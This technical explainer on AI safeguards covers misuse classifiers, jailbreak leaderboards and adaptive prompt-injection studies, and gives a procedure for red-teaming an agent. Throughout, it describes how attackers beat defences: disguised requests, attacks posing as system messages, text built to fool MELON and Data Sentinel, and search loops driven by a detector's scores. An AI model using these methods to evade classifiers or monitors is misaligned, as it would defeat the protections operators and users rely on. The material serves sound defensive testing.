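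Some of what developers have learned about misuse classifiers should apply to injection detectors too, since both have to be fast, recognise disguised text and leave harmless text alone. The measured success rates may not carry over, however. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs long, accurate answers to many questions, which gives a classifier thousands of tokens to examine, whereas someone hijacking an agent may need only one short tool call. On the other hand, a chatbot user sees every refusal and can try again at once, while an attacker who plants an injection in a hotel review usually can't see how a stranger's agent reacted.

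OpenAI tests its models separately against prompt injections and jailbreaks, and progress on one hasn't always meant progress on the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91 out of 1 on a test of injections into search and function calls, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.4, but it did only about as well against jailbreaks as its recent predecessors. The jailbreak test leaves out OpenAI's production classifiers, so it mainly reflects the model's training. But classifiers also learn from examples, so they too could be better at stopping one kind of attack than the other.

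### How Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built misuse classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English on what to allow and what to block. One rule for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry, and another forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers turn these rules into training data:

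1. A language model without refusal training writes harmless and harmful questions and answers for the categories in the constitution.
2. Software disguises these examples while keeping their meaning. It translates them, paraphrases them, applies known jailbreak techniques (which can include encodings) or combines several of these.
3. The model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
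4. The researchers add harmless text from other sources, so that the classifiers learn to let it through.

Training on disguised examples addresses the kind of gap that Lasso found in BrowseSafe, at least for disguises similar to those in the training data. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating more data.

One classifier checks the prompt. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block prompts that set up a code with the model, or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without the prompt. A second classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and predicts after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If $z_\tau$ is its raw score after token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ converts scores to probabilities, it stops the reply at the first token $t$ where

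$$\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau)>c$$

A lower threshold $c$ stops more harmful replies and also more harmless ones.

In the first large test, 405 people could earn up to $15,000 each for finding a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The early version also refused far more requests than later ones.

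One participant seemed to have won because the program around the classifier kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. An operator should therefore test the software that acts on a classifier's output as well as the classifier.

Sharma and colleagues then built an enhanced version for everyday use. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In a later public challenge, about 3,700 hours of attempts produced one universal jailbreak.

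The two human tests are more consistent than they look. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

This probability is still 5% when $\lambda=3/T$. So 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 1,000 hours, and participants in the public challenge found them less often than that. The real rate also depends on who is trying, since an expert's hour is more productive than a beginner's.

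### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in the 2025 design. An attacker could split a forbidden request across a long, harmless-looking document and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or with substitute names, which looked innocent to a classifier that read only the answer.

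Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. A tool-call classifier needs to see the traveller's request alongside the call for the same reason.

These attacks also had a drawback for the attacker, because they made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a graduate-level science test, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Errors like these could ruin instructions for making a weapon, but they protect the traveller much less, since forwarding an email takes little scientific reasoning.

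An exchange classifier is expensive to run on everything, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front of it. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$ and the first passes a share $p$ of traffic to the second, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+p\,c_2$$

In one version, a small language model did the first check with about a third of the compute of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Total compute was therefore $C\approx0.33c_2+0.10c_2=0.43c_2$, most of it from the first check. Replacing the small model with a probe makes $c_1$ almost zero, because the probe reuses activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about $0.055c_2$, roughly an eighth as much.

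The next table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design for this comparison, so its refusal rate differs from the earlier figure of 0.38 points.

| Design | Relative computation | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
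|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear. The final design also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but its advantage over the 2025 design could be due to chance. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

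Attackers found four jailbreaks that got past the 2025 design on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Nobody found one for the final design in about 1,736 hours. Bounty participants didn't find one for the third design in the table either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore limited evidence that a design will resist attackers with more skill or better software.

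### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI tried to measure that effort for attackers with little skill. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The team tested the attacks on leading models in June and July 2026 and called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cyberattacks.

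| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Each cost is roughly the price of testing one attack divided by the share of random attacks that are universal, which was 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also correct for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

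When no attack succeeds, the data can give only a lower bound on the cost. If none of $n$ random attacks works, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true share, calculated by the Wilson method, is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}$$

which is 0.38% for $n=1{,}000$. That is a small share of a very large number, because the 67 techniques can form more than 100 million different attacks. Several hundred thousand of these could work on Claude Fable 5 and a sample of 1,000 might still miss them all.

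The counts for the weaker models are probably too low because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified, while rarely marking a failure as a success. If those misses were spread evenly and each request got one attempt, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and not count as universal.

The dollar figures apply to someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The figures are still useful for comparing models. A chatbot that can be jailbroken with a $58 search lacks protections that its competitors already use, and a newer version may not fix this. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better overall in the other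 four domains.

The ranking is much less useful for judging the risk of hijacked agents, because Timm and colleagues sent their attacks as direct chat messages to models that had no tools and read no outside content. For that risk, an operator needs a test in which the attack is planted in text the agent reads. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, has a separate benchmark for this kind of indirect injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%. Gemini 4 Argon is newer than the Gemini model that did badly in FAR.AI's test, so Google may have improved its protection against both misuse and injection. Either way, the older model's misuse result would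 have been a poor guide to the newer model's resistance to injection.

### How experts broke models that passed

FAR.AI's attacks also failed to produce a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had already found one in six hours. The Decoder reports that this jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the institute's test, including multi-step agent tasks.

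The Institute reportedly had similar success with GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* cites OpenAI's system card as saying that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks supported long agentic tasks and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The Institute (AISI) had not confirmed this account on its website in late November 2026, when the site had a post about GPT-5.5 but none about GPT-5.6's safeguards.

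The results can all be true because the two groups tested different things. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance, apart from scripted follow-up messages, and excluded methods that revise an attack in response to a model's refusals. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't run the hardest possible test. An expert attacker can learn from each refusal. Cisco found a similar gap between single messages and longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with one message and 24.7% over several. Longer conversations didn't help against every model. Amazon's three Nova models resisted them better than single messages.

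Timing may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the Institute's test, and a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. Penligent says that OpenAI also fixed the GPT-5.6 attacks the Institute reported before release. FAR.AI tested both models after these changes. But if the Institute found a universal jailbreak in every round, fixing the earlier ones didn't prevent new ones.

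OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which may have removed the easiest ones to find.

The Institute's results change how to read a figure like $14,200. If five specialists had each worked on GPT-5.5 for the full six hours at $200 an hour, their labour would have cost $6,000, although their years of experience would be hard to buy. The cost of beating a classifier depends on who attacks it and how, so a price based on random search can't be the minimum for every attacker.

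Developers have still made attacks harder. Computer Weekly reports that the Institute's experts found some way past every system they tested, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

### Watching for repeated attempts

In February 2026, researchers at AISI introduced an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for two deployed classifiers. The search triggered many flags before it succeeded, so they advised developers to look for large numbers of flagged attempts across accounts in addition to judging each message individually.

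Counting flags can help a developer tell attackers from ordinary users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages will trigger 0.5 flags on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of that user triggering ten or more is less than one in a billion. Someone testing variations on an attack could trigger ten in minutes. The developer can then suspend the account or examine its messages before the attacker finds a version that works.

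In practice, the errors aren't independent. A toxicologist may trigger a chemical weapons classifier every day for good reasons, so a person should review such accounts before blocking them. An attacker can also spread attempts over hundreds of accounts, so developers need to connect accounts that send similar text or share payment details. OpenAI says its automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

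An agent's operator can do the equivalent by recording each flagged page or email with its source. Twenty slightly different flagged reviews on one hotel's page are better evidence of an attack than any one of them. But an attacker who knows which classifier the agent uses, and can download a copy, can practise on it without triggering any flags in the operator's logs. The developer of a hosted classifier can at least see the practice attempts.

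### A draft scale for rating jailbreaks

Once someone finds a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how urgently to fix it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and others, criticizes AI companies for disputing the severity of the jailbreaks that researchers report and setting their own timetables for fixing them. A common severity scale could settle some of these disputes.

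In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a common way to measure how serious it is when someone gets past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. It gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains:

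| What the score measures | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
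| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or large infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two scores measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. It is measured against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak may score lower in 2028 than in 2026. Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July.

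The scale rates separately the properties that a count of universal jailbreaks combines. The Institute's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would probably score high on capability gain, since they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. They would score lower on ease of discovery, because only experts found them. The Forum was accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then.

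The draft isn't much use for rating prompt injections. A planted review that makes an agent forward a traveller's booking gives the attacker no new ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it could score 0 on capability gain even if it worked every time. The Forum warns that a score of 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and leaves such cases to a platform's own policies and ordinary security ratings.

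## Testing a defence with attackers who adapt to it

An operator who has chosen a model, prompts and classifiers still needs to test whether they stop a determined attacker. The easiest check is a static test against a list of known attacks. If many of the attacks succeed, the operator has good reason to reject the defence, but a low success rate is weak evidence about what a real attacker could do.

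### Why known attacks make a defence look strong

The people who build a defence have usually seen the public lists of attacks. They may train a detector on those attacks, or adjust a prompt until the attacks stop working, and then test the defence on the same attacks or similar ones. A good result shows that the defence stops attacks its builders already knew about.

Real attackers write their attacks after the defence is built, so they can study it first. Papers and product documents describe the design of many defences, anyone can download some of the detectors, and attackers can learn the rest by trial and error. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows the design, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers.

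Web agent defences that score well against older attacks can fail against new ones. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, planted pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Several defences stopped nearly all of an older set of pop-ups, which stated their harmful purpose openly. The new pop-ups looked like ordinary requests to sign in or pass a security check, and the harmful link behind the button did not appear in screenshots of the page. They hijacked an undefended browser agent in 89.3% of runs. The better version of WARD, a detector built for web agents, lowered that only to 87.0%.

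Another detector, SnapGuard, held the rate to 15.9%. A small language model then revised each page over as many as ten rounds, using SnapGuard's feedback, and the rate rose to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity, which the plain test pages happened to fail. The attacker could see the values SnapGuard measured and change the background, so it had the means to pass that check.

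### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 defences that Willison's series describes, makes the fullest case for adaptive testing. Ten of the defences were against prompt injection and two were against jailbreaks. The research team included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

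All of their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores each one by trying it on the defended system, keeps the most promising and uses the results to write the next batch. In their pop-up tests, Zhang and colleagues write round $r$ of such a loop as

$$c_r=\mathcal{A}\big(\mathrm{desc}(D),\,g,\,c_0,\,\{(c_i,y_i)\}_{i<r},\,f_{r-1}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacking model, $\mathrm{desc}(D)$ is a plain-language description of the defence, $g$ is the user's task and $c_0$ is the original attack, the only one a static test uses. The pairs $(c_i,y_i)$ are the earlier versions of the attack and their outcomes, and $f_{r-1}$ is the defence's latest feedback.

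Nasr and colleagues ran the loop with four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient attacker uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of token would help most. This works poorly on language models. One well-known version needs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. The team used it on only one defence.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that practises on the defence and learns from its scores. The team gave it the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked.
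- A search attacker keeps a pool of candidates, which one language model rewrites and another grades from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human attackers numbered more than 500, in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded.

The table gives the results for eight of the defences against prompt injection. The adaptive rates come from the search attacker.

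| Defence | Type | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt repetition | Prompt | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret signal | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

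The detector figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's are for Llama 3.3 70B. With no defence, the static attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time, so even the static test showed that PromptGuard and Model Armor did little to stop it.

The low static rates in the first two rows are due in large part to the underlying model. On Meta-SecAlign, the static rate was 1% with spotlighting, but it was only 5% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static rate with spotlighting was 28%, barely better than with no defence. The adaptive rates also depend on the model. Search beat spotlighting in 99% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini figure, though they did not test this.

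The reinforcement-learning attacker was used against most of the other defences. It succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which both rely on training, and in 98% of cases against RPO, an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks.

### Why the prompts, training and detectors failed

Spotlighting and repetition are meant to keep the model's attention on the user's task. The search attacker responded by presenting the harmful action as a step that the task required. For example, a hotel review might contain a claim that the agent has to confirm the booking by email before it can compare prices. Repeating the traveller's question doesn't refute that claim, and may give the agent a reason to send the email.

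Training failed as a defence mainly because the attackers imitated messages from the system or developer. Their messages didn't look like the planted instructions that the models had learned to ignore in training.

The detectors faced text that resembled office routine, such as a note saying that company policy required a log entry for each calendar change. Such a note doesn't openly override the user, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block many real notes. The team also showed the search attacker each detector's confidence score, so the attacker could tell when a new wording looked less suspicious.

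*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* supports the general finding with tests on a different model, Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks still succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that were strongest on static benchmarks, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign.

### Defences that depend on a secret

MELON is harder to fool by wording alone, because it compares the agent's actions across two runs instead of judging the text directly. The first run is normal. In the second, the program replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool results. If the hotel agent tries to email the booking in both runs, the instruction to send it must have come from the review, since the summary task did not call for an email.

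Let $C(u,d)$ be the set of tool calls the agent makes when it has request $u$ and outside text $d$. If $u_0$ is the substitute request, MELON raises an alarm when

$$C(u,d)\cap C(u_0,d)\neq\varnothing$$

To get a harmful call $h$ past MELON, the attacker needs a text $d$ for which $h$ is in $C(u,d)$ but not in $C(u_0,d)$. An attacker who knows the design can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is doing the user's task, not when it is summarising. After the team described MELON to it, the search attacker quickly found this method and succeeded 95% of the time.

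Keeping MELON's design secret would not have protected it. Search still succeeded 76% of the time without any description of the design, because some of the texts it tried happened to work only alongside the user's real request. For example, text that presents an action as part of comparing hotels has little effect when the agent is only writing a summary.

Data Sentinel tells a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails, the program treats the text as an attack. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to pass this check while switching the main model between two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The main model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have without the defence. The successful text gradually redefined the task without telling the model to abandon it, so the detector still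 followed its own instruction to repeat the secret word.

### People against automated search

People and the search attacker both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because up to several hundred of them worked on a scenario and search had a single run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than search. The paper also lists human success rates of 0.0% per attempt for a few defended agents. Those figures must be rounded for the claim that people beat every challenge to hold.

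Automated attackers such as GPT-Red have since outperformed people in some tests, partly because they learn from earlier attempts. In one test by Wallace and colleagues, a model that refined its attack after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

### The eight-defence study and the limits of both

An earlier study separates the effect of adapting to a defence from the effect of simply trying harder. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models. They used gradients to find a string of tokens that made a planted instruction more effective. To beat a detector at the same time, they minimised

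$$\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{detect}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the agent starts to call the attacker's tool, $L_{\text{detect}}$ is low when the detector labels the text harmless, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the optimised ones on the first agent and 10% on the second.

The effect of adapting an attack is clearest for a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as most random-looking strings. Strings optimised without regard to the filter got past it and hijacked the two agents 24% and 22% of the time. When Zhan and colleagues also optimised the strings to sound natural, the rates rose to 76% and 61%. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight defences, although attacks on one of the agents had succeeded only 9% of the time before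 the researchers added any defence or optimised the attacks.

These attackers had full access to the internals of both the agent and its defences, which an attacker facing Claude or GPT does not have. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the study used 100 test cases. It tested each defence alone and did not measure how much the defences interfered with ordinary work.

Nasr and colleagues also tested most defences alone, but they paired the detectors and MELON with Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. PIGuard let through 61% of attacks on the ordinary Llama and 64% on Meta-SecAlign, so the extra training did not lower the final rate. It did raise the median number of queries before the first success, from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and from 13 to 77 with MELON.

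The team deliberately gave the attackers generous budgets, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. But successful searches usually needed only 13 to 110 queries, and search rarely improved after 200. The study doesn't report the money or working hours the attacks required. Its attack success rates also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and definitions of success differed. For example, an attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a chosen word, whereas attacks on most of the other defences had to trigger a harmful tool call.

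The team left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because attacks on them would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore concern defences that depend on a model's judgement.

### A procedure for testing one agent

The lessons of these studies translate into a test that an operator can run on a single product.

1. List the actions that count as a hijack. For the hotel agent, the list would include sending the booking to anyone the traveller has not named, whether by email or inside a web address. It should also include some harmless but irrelevant actions. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave their attackers random tool calls as goals, because a model may refuse an obviously harmful order and still be easy to steer with planted text.

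2. Tell the testers how the defence works. Give them the system prompt, the rules and the detector's name, but let them change only what a real attacker could change. Wallace and colleagues restrict GPT-Red to one tool result or a few unprivileged files. Extra access can change the result, so the report should state it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the attacker, never beat Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts per scenario when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but it won in 8% of scenarios when it could read that reasoning.

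3. Set a budget of attempts, hours and money, and report the success rate at several points within it. A test that stops after 10 attempts would miss most of what search found in the 12-defence study. Let the attacker carry lessons from one scenario to the next, as a person would. When Kurakin and colleagues allowed this, their strongest attacker beat Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95% of scenarios, compared with 65% when it started each one without any stored strategies.

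4. Start from attacks that have worked elsewhere, especially on robust models, and let the testers revise them. *IterInject* (2026) seeds its automated attacker with 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues drew from their competition. Include encodings as well. The search attacker in the 12-defence study tried hexadecimal, Base64, misspellings and several languages without any special prompting. If the agent can run code, the list should include encrypted text with the key supplied.

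5. Use automated attackers and people. Programs can make hundreds of attempts overnight, and people may notice something about the product that a program was never told to look for. The attacking model should be at least as capable as the one it attacks, and it must be willing to do the job. A model that refuses to write attacks makes the defence look better than it is.

6. Check each success against the record of what the agent did. If the goal was to send an email, look for the call to the email tool and the address in it.

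7. Run the agent's ordinary work with the defence on. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, so much of its apparent strength may come from blocking too much. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends measuring delay and how often the agent asks the user for approval.

8. Repeat the test whenever the model, prompts, tools or detectors change, and use new attacks. Once developers have trained on the old ones, those attacks have become a static test.

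Zhang and colleagues' retraining of WARD shows what can go wrong in the last two steps. After they retrained it on their pop-ups, the hijack rate for the browser agent fell from 87.0% to 0%. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%, so WARD had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 87.0% was measured on the fixed pages, which suggests that the researchers did not let an attacker adapt to the retrained version. If so, the 0% is no better evidence than the low scores that their study overturned.

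### When the automated judge is wrong

A large test produces too many results for people to read, so testers often use a language model or classifier to decide which attacks succeeded. These judges can be fooled, and an attacker that learns from their scores may learn to fool the judge instead of beating the defence. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned that repeating the target word many times raised its score. The model was only echoing the repetition, so the high scores did not measure how well the defence worked. For this reason, the team checked all its reported attacks by hand.

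Judges also miss real successes, as FAR.AI's grader often did, and these errors make a defence look stronger than it is. Someone reading the winning attacks will usually discover false successes, which make a defence look weaker, but nobody reads the thousands of attempts marked as failures. Testers should therefore examine a random sample of the failures too.

Checking the agent's actions with ordinary software removes much of this uncertainty, but the software can also be wrong. AgentDojo's built-in checks sometimes failed during the human competition, and people had to rule on appeals. Kurakin and colleagues compare the text in a tool call with the attacker's goal by counting characters and ignoring their order. An email address with two letters swapped would therefore get a perfect score, even though the message would go to the wrong place.

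The results depend just as much on how a test defines a successful attack. In the pop-up tests, typing any text into the attacker's sign-in page counted as a compromise, even if it wasn't a real password. Zhang and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by also recording whether the agent reached the page and whether it interacted with the page. An operator can use these stages to see where a defence stopped the attack. If an agent often reaches the page but never enters anything, only the last layer of protection is working.

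### What a failed attack campaign shows

If testers follow the whole procedure and never hijack the agent, that result still depends on the attacker they used. Kurakin and colleagues measured how much by running teams of AI agents that shared notes while searching for attacks in 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attacking model succeeded within 150 attempts.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
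|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

A tester with only the three Flash models would have recorded no successes against Gemini 4 Argon. With 100 scenarios, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies to the same attacker on more scenarios of the same kind, not to a better attacker. Argon itself, as the attacker, succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, and in 34% when it used its full budget of up to 320 attempts.

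The researchers measured the 34% with the defences outside the model switched off. The target actions were also harmless, so the model had less reason to refuse. The figure therefore doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed against Google's products. In a separate test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

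A failed campaign is evidence that the defence works only if the same attackers succeed when the operator turns it off. In that case, the defence stops those attackers, or at least makes success take more resources than they have. If they also fail with the defence off, the operator can't learn anything about it from the campaign and needs stronger attackers.

Understanding why attacks failed gives more confidence in a defence than running more of them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. An engineer can read such a filter to work out which replies it will block and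 what the 15,000 attacks might have missed, such as a secret that the model writes in an encoding the filter doesn't decode.

### Signs of a weak test

The easiest fault to spot in a vendor's report is a missing baseline, the attack's success rate without the defence. In the 12-defence study, the static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. Anyone who tested a new detector on that model with that attack could have advertised an attack success rate of 0%, even if the detector did nothing. A search-based attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

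The dates of the attacks and the testers' instructions are also worth checking. If all the attacks are older than the defence, or the testers did not know what they were attacking, the test was close to static, even if it is described as adaptive. Making many attempts doesn't correct this when most of them reword one idea.

Another warning sign is an attacker that does no better when given more turns. Kurakin and colleagues tried a publicly available attack program on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. Changing the number of turns did not seem to help, but their own attacker succeeded three times as often on the same scenarios. A success rate that stays flat may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker has no other effective attacks, and a tester can find out which only by using a different attacker.

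## Turning an attack success rate into an expected number of hijacks

An operator can measure an attack success rate, such as 0.5%, in a test. Whether that is low enough depends on how often the agent will encounter attacks and who wrote them. The expected number of hijacks is simple to calculate, but some of the inputs are hard to estimate, and a plausible change in one of them can multiply the result by 100.

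### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At $p=0.5\%$, this gives about 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500.

Independence means that the result of one attempt tells us nothing about the next, which is rarely true of attacks on an agent. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but all the successes fell on 13 of the 37 tasks. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, the rate on those 13 tasks would have been

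$$0.5\%\times\frac{37}{13}\approx1.4\%$$

An attacker who made 100 independent attempts on one of the weak tasks would then have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Nobody succeeded on the other 24 tasks. If the true success rate on those tasks was zero, the average chance over all 37 tasks is about 27%, not 39%.

Neither average is much use to an operator whose agent does only one job. The relevant rate is 76% if that job resembles a weak task, and lower but not necessarily zero if it resembles one of the others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 per task. Even if all 324 attempts on a task failed, the true success rate could be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence.

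The results of Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface also depart from the formula. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, eight would have given a 79% chance of at least one success, but the attacker needed 200 to reach 78.6%. The attacker probably succeeded early in the easy scenarios, leaving only the hard ones.

The rate also depends on the kind of agent. Opus 4.5's rate was 1.1% when it operated a graphical interface and 0.6% when it called tools. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 16.2% and 8.9%.

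### How many attacks the agent reads

The formula for repeated attempts applies to an attacker who keeps trying. For an agent that reads whatever it finds, the operator also needs to know how many pages carry an attack. If the agent reads $N$ pages, a share $a$ of them carry one, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of hijacks is

$$E[H]=N\,a\,p$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents read a million pages a year and that one page in 10,000 carries a planted attack. The agents then read 100 such pages a year. If 0.5% of these attacks succeed, the company should expect 0.5 hijacks a year, or one every two years on average.

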